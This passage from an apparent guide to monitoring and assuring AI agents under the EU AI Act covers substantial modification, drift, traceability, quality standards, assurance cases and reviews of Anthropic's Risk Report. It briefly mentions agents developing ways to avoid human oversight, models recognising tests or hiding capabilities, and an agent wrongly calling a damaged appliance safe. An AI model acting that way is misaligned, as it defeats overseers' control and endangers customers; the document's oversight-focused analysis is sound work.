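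Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it for internal promotions too, adds attendance and performance data, and has it analyse video recordings. If the original assessment did not cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or adjusts the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings.

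Moving the cut-off changes who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same. If the share of women on the shortlist falls from 45% to 30%, the retailer has good reason to think the risk of discrimination has risen.

The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026, so Schnurr looks to related rules. Under the Blue Guide, a software change creates a new product if three conditions are met: it alters the original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. A similar factor in the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible.

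Small changes can also add up. Suppose the refund agent starts with 0.5% wrong refunds, and the retailer accepts any update that raises this rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Three updates could each pass and together bring the rate to 1.1%, above the retailer's limit of 1%. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks for such accumulation, but otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. A deployer can check for accumulated changes by comparing each new version with the one it first approved as well as with the previous one.

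### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any system, so a scheduled replacement of the language model might also be exempt.

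The law does not settle how precise the plan has to be. A provider could foresee a change in its plan without describing the effects, for example by writing that it will install newer models as they become available. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, because a broad one leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed procedure. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application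 for each one. The guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the modifications that still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA generally expects planned changes to keep the device within its intended use.

A retailer could use the same three parts for its refund agent, although no law requires it.

| Part of the plan | Possible entry for a new language model |
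|---|---|
| Modification | A newer release from the same company, with the same instructions, tools and limits |
| Method | Replay 1,000 labelled claims, then try the model on 5% of live claims for two weeks; reject it if accuracy falls by more than one percentage point |
| Impact | Wrong refusals may rise for customers who write in a second language, so report their results separately |

A new tool or a higher refund limit would fall outside this plan and need its own assessment.

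The two regimes differ mainly in who reads the plan beforehand. FDA staff review a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in its guide that under the AI Act the provider carries out its own assessment for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit. An overly broad plan for a hiring agent might therefore go unchallenged until an authority asks for the file.

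AESIA reports that outside assessments of medical devices in Spain have taken 6 to 12 months on average and are now reaching 18. If a model company releases a new version every few months, a provider that needed such a review for each one would still be waiting for one review when the next version came out. Planning changes in advance is therefore worthwhile, provided that the plan includes tests that a new version can fail.

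### Drift that nobody can trace

These rules depend on somebody being able to tell when a system has changed, which Nannini and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* is not always possible. They accept that an agent may choose among documented tools or look up documents without leaving its assessed limits, if the provider anticipated and tested this behaviour. They are more concerned about gradual changes that no release or edit marks. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, build up memory that alters its decisions, or develop ways to avoid human oversight.

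According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider of a high-risk agent must show that people can oversee it effectively, that it is accurate and robust, that its logs let others trace what it did, and that it continues to comply after release. The provider can only show this if it knows whether the agent still behaves as it did during the assessment. But an agent's answers vary anyway, and without a saved record of its state, nobody can distinguish ordinary variation from a lasting shift. They therefore conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market.

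The reasoning is persuasive, but the word "currently" is out of date. The paper appeared in April 2026 and describes the requirements as already binding, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. The conclusion is therefore a warning about what providers will have to be able to show once the requirements apply.

The conclusion also applies only to drift that nobody can trace, and Nannini and colleagues describe how to trace it. The provider saves copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and monitors the agent's behaviour against the assessed baseline. It also sets thresholds that trigger reassessment and writes down how it will decide whether a change is a substantial modification.

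Saved copies let a team measure how much an agent's decisions vary when nothing has changed. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 old claims twice through the copy it approved, and the two runs differ on 30 decisions. If the current agent differs from that copy on 35, the team has little reason to suspect a change. If it differs on 110, the agent has almost certainly changed, and the team can swap the memory, instructions and tools back one at a time to find out why.

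This method requires access to the old model, which the retailer cannot copy if it runs on another company's servers. The team should therefore run the test claims several times and save the answers while the old release is still available. Nannini and colleagues note that there are hardly any validated methods for measuring how groups of agents behave when they work together, so their argument is harder to answer for such groups.

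### When a changed system is still the same one

Even if a team can trace every change, it still has to decide how much change is too much. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, connects this to an old philosophical puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced the planks. Ferrario's answer depends on what a system does instead of what it consists of. An AI system remains the same over time if it keeps three things:

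- its core function
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements it has to meet to count as working properly
- its trustworthiness level, meaning how well it meets them overall

The level combines measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few broad steps, like the star ratings in car safety tests. Small changes within a step do not matter, but a move to a different step is a reason to consider reassessment.

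Ferrario applies these criteria to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. On Ferrario's account, the constraints and explanations alter the profile, and the retraining probably reflects a fall in the level, so the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for these changes.

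The provider has also sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If each retrains the system on its own patients' data, results from one will apply less and less to the others. Ferrario argues that the AI Act gives no test for deciding when two copies count as the same system. Similarly, a retailer that relies on its vendor's test results should ask which configuration produced them, because they may not apply to the one it uses.

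This approach explains why a new model does not always make a new system. Its weakness is that it combines several measures into one level. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary fall in one measure if the others stayed high, but the Act's requirements apply separately. A hiring agent might become more accurate overall while rejecting more older applicants, and its combined score could stay at the same level. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify the weights, which would make such a trade-off visible but would not prevent it. Taken literally, the criterion would also treat a much improved system as a new one, which could discourage repairs.

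The best reply to both papers is probably to set a separate minimum for each requirement and test the current agent against a saved copy of the version that the provider first assessed. The provider reassesses the agent if any measure falls below its minimum or if the purpose changes. The provider also leaves out features whose effects it cannot measure, such as memory between cases. This makes Ferrario's general idea something an auditor can check, and answers much of the objection by Nannini and colleagues for agents that work alone. The tests can still miss rare behaviour that the test claims do not provoke, so staff must keep sampling live cases.

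### A new use with no new code

Suppose the retailer starts to let customers pay by instalments, so its finance department has to judge who is creditworthy. An employee notices that the refund agent writes a short summary of every case, and some summaries mention that a customer is short of money or has made three claims this year. Within a few months, the department reads these summaries before most of its credit decisions. The agent's configuration and limits have not changed, and it still gives no advice on credit.

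Judging creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk counts as its provider. It is unsettled whether a deployer modifies the purpose in this way when its staff read the system's summaries to judge creditworthiness. Schnurr describes a similar case in which HR employees use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the applicants themselves, and finds it unclear whether their company becomes a provider.

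The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people. Summarizing a person's financial difficulties may well count as profiling. An employee who occasionally looks at a summary is probably misusing the agent, but a written procedure that requires the summary for every application looks much more like a new purpose.

Article 25 is harder to apply when nobody chose the new use. For example, an agent with wide access might begin sending its summaries to another agent that approves instalments, without anyone having deliberately modified its purpose. Schnurr wants the Commission to clarify who would be responsible in such a case.

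Once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself if it became a provider. The vendor would normally have to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A careful vendor will have done so, and the retailer could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

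The existing test results would hardly help either. They show whether the agent decides refunds correctly, but not whether people who complain about broken lamps repay their debts. On Ferrario's account, the retailer now has a different system because the function has changed, even though every file is identical.

The agent's traces would not have shown any of this because they end when the agent closes the refund case, so the retailer has to check records kept outside the agent.

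| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Access log for the summaries | Finance staff opened none in August and 1,150 in November |
| Permission requests | In September, finance asked for access "for customer background" |
| Instalment decisions | Some notes quote a summary or cite a refund case number |
| Inventory entry for the agent | Finance is not on the list of departments that use its output |
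| Complaints | A customer asks why a damage claim counted against an application |

The access log is stronger evidence when the team matches it with the decisions. If finance decided 1,200 applications in November, and an employee had opened the applicant's summary in the ten minutes before the decision in 1,020 of them (85%), the summaries are evidently part of the decision process.

A simple rule could have caught the change in September by alerting the agent's owner whenever a new department gets access to its output. The rule would miss a customer service employee who pastes summaries into emails to finance, because the log would show only ordinary reading. The quality assurance team should also ask finance staff every few months what information they use, or add that question to the form for instalment decisions.

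If the retailer does not want to take on a provider's role, it can withdraw finance's access the same day. Staff should then reconsider, without the refund history, the applications that finance refused after reading a summary.

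## Linking monitoring results to enterprise requirements and compliance evidence

If the retailer withdraws finance's access to the refund summaries, it may have to explain why, perhaps to the head of finance that week and to an authority two years later. It then has to link entries in an access log to the limit that finance crossed, and that limit to the law it is based on. Traceability means that people can follow these links in both directions, from a requirement to the stored records and back.

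### From a requirement to a record

A complete chain starts with a requirement, which may come from the business, a law or a safety concern. A limit makes the requirement specific enough to check, a measure shows how well the agent keeps to the limit, and a threshold separates acceptable figures from unacceptable ones. Next come the result for a given period, the decision someone made because of it, and a record of the whole chain. The table shows the chain for three of the refund agent's requirements through November 2026.

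| Requirement | Limit | Measure | Threshold | Result | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Business:** customers with damaged goods get their money promptly | Correct refund within five days | Staff check 400 random valid claims, including abandoned ones | At least 97% | 384 of 400 (96.0%) | Check 1,200 more claims | Case numbers, staff labels, configuration 37 |
| **Legal:** sellers are liable for faulty goods for at least two years | Claims on orders 60 or more days old go to staff | A rule counts such claims that the agent refused itself | None | 3 of 1,150 | Reopen the three claims; repair the handover | Traces, old and new rule, letters to customers |
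| **Safety:** damaged appliances must not injure customers | The agent never tells a customer that a damaged appliance is safe | Staff read every conversation about the safety of a damaged appliance | None | 1 of 310 | Phone the customer; staff take over claims for appliances | Trace, note of the call, permission change |

The agent may have met its business target even though its measured rate of 96% is below it, because a sample of 400 leaves a 95% interval of about 93.6% to 97.5%. If the rate stays at 96% across all 1,600 claims, the interval will narrow to about 94.9% to 96.9%, and the retailer will know that the agent fell short. The monitoring plan should state in advance what happens when the interval includes the threshold. Otherwise, managers can treat 96% as a pass or a failure depending on whether they like the agent.

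A lawyer who wants to know whether the retailer respects its two-year liability would read the legal row from left to right. She would find three wrong refusals and could check whether those customers got a proper answer.

Reading from right to left is more useful when someone wants to undo a decision. In March, a new manager might notice that staff still handle every claim for heaters and toasters, and want to return this work to the agent. She can trace the permission change back to a customer whom the agent told that a cracked heater was safe, and from there to the safety requirement. This shows her what the agent would have to demonstrate before it could take the work back. If she saw only the permission setting, she might take it for a leftover from an old test and remove it.

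### Requirements without a measure, and measures without a requirement

A measure can test several requirements or only part of one, so a team with dozens of each can easily lose track of which measures test which requirements. The team can record these links in a grid with a row for each requirement and a column for each measure, entering 1 where the measure tests the requirement and 0 where it does not. A row of zeros marks a requirement that no measure tests.

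| Requirement | Sample of refunds | Ledger check | Judge's flags on credit | Average message length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only entitled people are paid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At most €200 per order | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No advice on credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally good claims fare equally well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody is measuring a requirement whose row adds up to zero, and a measure whose column adds up to zero serves no requirement. The retailer has no measure of equal treatment. It could have staff decide a random sample of claims again and compare the agent's wrong refusals across neighbourhoods. If that costs too much, a named manager can accept the gap in writing, so that others at least don't assume somebody is checking.

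The average message length has no known purpose. The retailer could stop calculating it, but should first ask whoever introduced it. Perhaps customers complained that long replies confused them, which would mean there is a requirement nobody wrote down. An unexplained measure that uses personal data, such as a score for each customer's mood, is a bigger problem, because data protection law allows personal data to be used only for a stated purpose.

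A 1 in the grid means only that someone believes the measure tests the requirement. To check this, a colleague who did not design the measure can ask what figure it would show if the agent broke the limit, then plant a few such cases to see whether it does. Each measure also needs a threshold and a named person who acts on the result. Of 14 requirements, 12 might have a measure, but only nine a threshold as well, and only seven all three. A dashboard showing "12 of 14 covered" would then overstate the retailer's control, because the retailer can respond properly on only seven.

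### Articles 17 and 72 of the AI Act

Parts of this chain are a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires them to have a quality management system, which consists of documented policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. The *Article 17* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk lists thirteen required elements, including a compliance strategy that covers modifications; tests before, during and after development at a stated frequency; monitoring after release; record-keeping; and an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for each element.

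Smaller providers may have simpler quality management systems if these still protect people as much as the Act requires. Financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial law, but they still need the Act's own procedures for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

According to the European Commission, Article 72 requires providers to base their monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. An authority can therefore compare what a provider promised to measure with what it measured. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and, where relevant, include an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, the vendor of a hiring agent might have to examine whether a second system that schedules interviews treats the agent's ranking as a final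 decision.

The provider may use data from deployers or from other sources. In practice, the vendor of the hiring agent can hardly do without the retailer's data, because only the retailer knows whom it interviewed and hired. The contract should specify which figures the retailer must send, how often, and for which version of the agent.

Article 72(3) originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The amended text instead calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. This gives providers some freedom to design their own plans, but for systems in the listed high-risk fields, the high-risk requirements apply only three months after the guidance is due. A provider that waits for the template would have little time to collect baseline data, so it makes sense to draft a plan now, and the seven columns of the first table would be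 a reasonable start.

### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 of the EU AI Act lists what a quality management system must contain but gives little detail on how to build one. The European standard EN 18286:2026 supplies that detail. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote the standard, calls it the first published standard in support of the Act.

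The Official Journal has also cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 was published. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. Authorities can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, as the law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Because this standard covers quality management, following it does not show that a hiring agent is accurate or that people can oversee the agent properly.

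CMS describes the October 2025 draft, so details may differ in the final text. Under that draft, a provider translates each legal requirement into verifiable system requirements and tests these before release. Monitoring after release must be proactive and systematic, covering the system's performance, its interactions, the remaining risks, and whether the measures against those risks work. The provider draws on logs, complaints, incidents, reports from authorities and feedback from deployers. If it needs a deployer's help, it must say so in the instructions for use. The provider also sets clear thresholds for corrective action, and managers review whether the whole system is effective.

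The draft text from CEN defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and notes that this differs from the general quality standard ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations. The business row of the retailer's first table would fall outside this definition, since no part of the AI Act requires a refund within five days. The draft defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. This is useful to a quality assurance team because it draws attention to whether the limits themselves are adequate. The retailer's 60-day limit would fail validation once the shop sells sofas that take ten weeks to arrive, even if the agent never breaks it.

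### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many vendors will instead present a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), slides from a webinar by the British certification company BSI, explains how that standard differs from EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 is used to assess whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is used to assess whether a provider's quality management system ensures that each of a defined set of AI systems complies with the AI Act throughout its life.

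| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor examines | The organisation's management system for AI | Quality management for a defined set of AI systems |
| Tests of each system | Requirements for the process; the organisation selects controls | Requirements and tests for each system |
| Monitoring after release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | A plan and data for each system |
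| Reporting serious incidents | No matching requirement | A required procedure |
| Presumption under Article 17 | No | Yes, for the parts it covers |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found the vendor's management system met the standard, within a stated scope and at the time of the audit. This has some value, because a vendor that assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance is more likely to notice a fault and tell its customers. However, the certificate does not show that the refund agent stays within its limit of €200 per order, or even that the auditor examined the agent. The retailer should ask for the certificate's scope, the list of controls the vendor selected, and recent results for the version of the agent that the retailer uses.

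EN 18286 would not solve this problem for the refund agent, which is probably not high-risk. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for a provider of systems that are not high-risk, an auditor could assess about 47% of the standard's clauses without changes and about 37% after some reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% lose their content. They warn that the certified quality becomes nearly meaningless unless the provider declares which requirements it is using instead.

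BSI sells certification and testing, so this warning is fairly candid. Elsewhere the slides state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. That overstates the law, since providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, and ordinary deployers have no conformity assessment duty.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that explains why the evidence is sufficient, which a certificate or a table of results does not do. It states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. A short assurance case for the refund agent's payments might read as follows.

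**Main claim:** In November 2026, configuration 37 kept its payments within the agent's intended purpose.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No order received more than €200 without an employee's approval | Nightly comparison of all 30,000 refunds with the order database |
| At most 1% of refunds went to people who were not entitled | Warehouse inspections for 1,000 random refunds, of which four were wrong |
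| The evidence covers all the agent's refunds | Payment service's list of accounts and keys that can issue refunds |

The agent's payments stayed within its purpose if it paid the right people and never paid too much, and if the checks for both covered every payment.

Four wrong refunds in 1,000 give a 95% upper bound of about 0.9%, so the sample supports the second claim. A colleague who reads the argument might still object that none of the evidence shows where the money went. The agent must pay refunds to the original payment method, but a thief who has taken over a customer's account could have an otherwise correct refund sent to another card. The team should add a claim that refunds go to the original payment method, with a rule that compares the card charged with the card refunded. The argument also covers only refunds that the agent paid, so it does not show whether the agent wrongly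 refused honest customers.

New monitoring results can strengthen the case. If configuration 37 is still in use in December and that month's sample also contains four wrong refunds in 1,000, the upper bound for the two months combined falls to about 0.7%.

Monitoring results can also weaken a compliance claim. Twelve wrong refunds in December's sample would give an estimate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The retailer could then no longer say that the agent met its limit in December, but the sample would not show that the agent had exceeded it either. An earlier result can also stop supporting the claim even though the reported figure is still correct. If the retailer discovers that warehouse inspectors recognise only two in three false claims, the four wrong refunds found in November would represent about six, and the upper bound would rise to about 1.4%.

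A change to the agent can make evidence out of date without contradicting it. If configuration 38 introduces a new language model on 1 December, the November sample is still good evidence about November but weak evidence of which customers the new model will pay. The retailer's tests of the €200 check remain valid because that check does not depend on the model.

### What makes evidence good

Evidence has to be relevant to the exact claim it supports. Accuracy on customers' decided claims is poor evidence of good service if many customers give up before getting a decision. A vendor's benchmark score may be even less relevant if it comes from another shop with different customers.

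Readers also need to know the measurement's error, such as the share of departures that an AI judge misses. Each figure should come with the system version, the period it covers and the date it was calculated. Because the warehouse's findings arrive late, counting November's wrong refunds on 1 December will usually give a lower figure than counting them on 31 December, and a reader who compares the two figures may suspect manipulation.

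Integrity means that nobody has altered the evidence and that another person can repeat the calculation from the stored cases. This requires keeping the program that selected the cases and a list of any cases the team left out. If an analyst sets aside twelve "unclear" refunds from the 1,000 and reports four wrong ones among the rest, the true share of wrong refunds in the sample could be between 0.4% and 1.6%.

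Independence depends on who chose the sample, who labelled it and who paid for the work. It also matters between pieces of evidence. If a report on wrong refunds and a report on complaints both use the agent's own log, one logging fault can make both wrong, so they are not two independent reasons to trust the agent.

Independence and recency can conflict. An outside laboratory's test is independent, but the retailer may have replaced the tested version by the time the results arrive. The retailer's own figures are recent but less independent. An assurance case can use both if it states the weakness of each.

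### An early attempt at third-party assurance

The law requires outside scrutiny of some high-risk systems. Under the procedure on the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VII* page, a notified body (an organisation authorised to assess products) examines the provider's technical documentation and quality management system, and keeps the latter under surveillance. Most other systems have no such procedure.

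*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assurance framework that outside professionals could use. It sets five requirements for the framework, which should examine both how people built a system and what resulted, cover the system's whole life and everyone involved, give clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and come with evidence that it works.

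The assessor first identifies the leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people. A responsibility matrix shows which of them should know about each stage, from the original idea to monitoring. The assessor interviews them with prepared questions, collects data, code and documents, and rates both the process and the outcome for each topic on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives one of four overall grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. This is sensible because it prevents a company from passing by withholding its records.

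The researchers tried this on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large company about a retired tool for tagging business documents, and seven at a public agency about a tool, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance. The interviews uncovered problems. One interviewee said the company had wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. In one of the projects, the team had consulted users so little that a designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for".

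The trials tested the method's questions about process much more thoroughly than its ratings of outcomes, because the researchers did not collect performance figures, data or documentation for either system. Neither system was in use, so the trials show little about how well the method would assess monitoring after release. Six experts found the framework broadly sound, but the researchers had recruited them partly through their own contacts. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that funded the work, along with NIST.

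Experts also doubted that companies would volunteer for third-party assurance. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, because internal teams know the business and the system better. The retailer could still require it in a contract, at least for an agent that could do serious harm, though the contract would probably cost more.

### When outsiders accept the conclusion but not the evidence

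Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's own AI models and is organised much like an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, contains eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment, partly by monitoring how its staff use the models. The report also lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

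METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

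That last criticism is the most important one for anybody who collects compliance evidence. A clean result supports a claim only to the extent that an unsafe system would have produced a different one. In terms of odds,

odds of safety after a clean result = odds before × P(clean if safe) ÷ P(clean if unsafe).

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a system is safe, and a safe system passes the tests 95% of the time. A clean result raises the reviewer's confidence to only about 84% if an unsafe system would pass 70% of the time, but to about 97% if an unsafe system would pass 10% of the time, even though the test report might look the same in both cases.

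The reason for accepting a conclusion also determines how long it remains valid. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, a more capable model could invalidate the argument within months. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, the conclusion might also apply to the next model once someone has tested the safeguards on that model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

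Giving a reviewer more access does not guarantee that the public learns more. In November, METR reviewed the report's section on automated AI research using extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it contained information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on much of the rest.

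A retailer faces a smaller version of this problem when its vendor shares only a summary of an outside audit. The retailer can ask the auditor which supporting claims they accepted, doubted or could not examine, since a single verdict of "low risk" doesn't show this.

### Paperwork or a documented trail

Critics of compliance evidence argue that it rewards organisations for producing documents. A table with every cell filled in looks the same whether the measures are good or useless. If managers' bonuses depend on the number of requirements marked green, they have a reason to choose easy thresholds. Preparing the evidence also takes time away from checking the system. Someone who spends ten hours formatting a report could have read 120 traces in that time.

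The research partly supports the critics. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues worry that companies will use frameworks like theirs for performative compliance, and they cite earlier work in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Their framework is based on the premise that better processes lead to better systems, which they consider widely accepted, but they acknowledge that testing it rigorously would require long studies in several fields.

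However, records help when people forget or leave. In the housing project, three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work done long ago. Records also help with faults that nobody foresaw, as the dated list of changes did with the parcel fault. A customer who challenges a refusal a year later has a much better chance if the retailer can show which rule the agent applied.

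Both sides have a point, depending on how an organisation produces and uses its documents. A trace that the system writes while it runs takes much less work to produce than a report assembled the week before an audit, and it is harder to embellish. Small organisations should therefore put most of their effort into automatic records and keep the written argument to a page or two for each important claim.

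The retailer can also test its audit trail. Each quarter, someone outside the team could pick five requirements at random and check whether each can be traced to the original traces, then pick five past decisions and check whether the reasons for them can be found. The team could also plant a serious departure and see whether it appears in the report that senior managers read. If staff detect the departure but the report still shows a green mark, the fault is in the reporting, and more sampling will not fix it.

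## Staff, authority and gaps in control

All the methods described so far depend on people with the time and authority to use them. Even with clear limits, complete traces and an accurate AI judge, the retailer could still fail to correct departures because its only reviewer is on leave or the head of customer service ignores her.

### What a quality assurance function needs

Reviewing the refund agent takes several skills that one person rarely has. Reviewers must know the refund policy and consumer law well enough to spot a misleading reply. They must also be able to query the payment ledger, draw a random sample and calculate an error rate. When a reply looks wrong, they have to work out from the trace whether the model, the instructions or a connected system caused it. The retailer can probably find the first skill among its experienced customer service staff, but it may have to hire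 or borrow people with the others.

Ordinary users need some training too, because they are often the first to notice a fault. By August 2025, only 1,800 of the Ontario government's 55,000 staff (3%) had completed its optional course on responsible AI use, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

Reviewers should be able to read traces, the payment ledger, complaints and the configuration history without asking the agent's owner each time. If they have to ask, the owner learns which cases they are examining and can delay the answer. Read-only access is enough for nearly all of this work, and logging what reviewers open helps protect customers' privacy.

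Reviewers' independence depends largely on whom they report to. The head of customer service owns the refund agent, so its reviewers need a different manager and bonuses that do not depend on what the agent saves. The people who build a change also shouldn't deploy it. In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported that the country's tax office had not separated these duties for two of 14 AI models it had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024, although its own policy required it to.

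Keeping reviewers too far from the operating team also causes problems. A reviewer who never talks to customer service may not hear that the warehouse closed for a week, and may record the resulting delays as the agent's mistakes. Reviewers can sit with the operating team and report to someone outside it.

Staff who are authorised to stop the agent also need the software permissions to do it. If a reviewer's job description lets her suspend refunds, she needs an account that can do so at any hour, and she should try it on a test copy every few months. The retailer also needs a rule for settling disagreements. If the agent's owner wants to restart it and the reviewer objects, both could send written reasons to a named director, who decides within a day.

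### Three lines and two organisations

Banks commonly divide such work into three lines of defence: front-line operations, risk management teams and internal auditors. In the US government report *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) compare this to the way some hospitals make several groups responsible for evaluating AI. The retailer could divide the work on its refund agent similarly.

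| Line | Who at the retailer | Regular work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Customer service | Handles complaints, updates instructions, repairs faults | Benefits from the agent's savings |
| Risk and quality | Quality assurance staff | Read samples and flags, confirm repairs, restrict the agent | Depend on the operating team for knowledge of the work |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Test whether the other two lines do their work | Look rarely, and may lack technical skills |

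Internal auditors should check the reviewers' work rather than repeat it. They might, for example, take 20 closed findings and check whether anyone fixed the cause of each, or ask why the reviewers found nothing in July.

With three lines, each group may assume that another has done the checking. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 made more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. It is unclear from the answers whether the groups had agreed who would do what. Several groups can discuss the results of a check, but one named person should be responsible for carrying it out.

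An organisation can also lose track of its internal auditors' warnings. In March 2022, the Australian tax office's internal auditors told its audit committee about gaps they had found in how the office governed AI. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the internal auditors carried out no organisation-wide audit of AI between July 2022 and March 2024, and the tax office could no longer find their March 2022 advice.

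The provider and the deployer also have to agree which of them does the work. Besides the provider's monitoring duty, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor operation in line with the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the refund agent, the contract has to set out this division of work. Some tasks need both parties. For example, testing a new model on the retailer's old claims before it goes live requires the vendor's new release and the retailer's labelled cases. Unless the contract names one party to organise the test, each may expect the other to do it.

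Public bodies often buy AI without settling such matters. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten New South Wales agencies that made significant use of AI or had the potential to. Only one had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, a trade news report on the audit. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that some officials had difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. GAO also lists monitoring performance and obtaining data rights among the concerns about buying AI. An agency without experts when it buys AI may well sign a contract that denies its reviewers the records they will need later.

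### How many reviewers the work takes

The earlier estimates allowed five minutes to read a case. Recording the decision and the reason takes about another minute, so a reviewer can finish ten cases an hour.

In a month with 40,000 cases, the retailer's AI judge flags 976. Reading these takes 98 hours, and reading 400 random cases takes another 40. The total of 138 hours is about one full-time job, at 150 working hours a month. Reading all 40,000 cases would take 4,000 hours, or about 27 people. For *V* cases a month, the hours needed are

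0.1 × (0.0244 × *V* + 400),

where 0.0244 is the share of cases that the judge flags.

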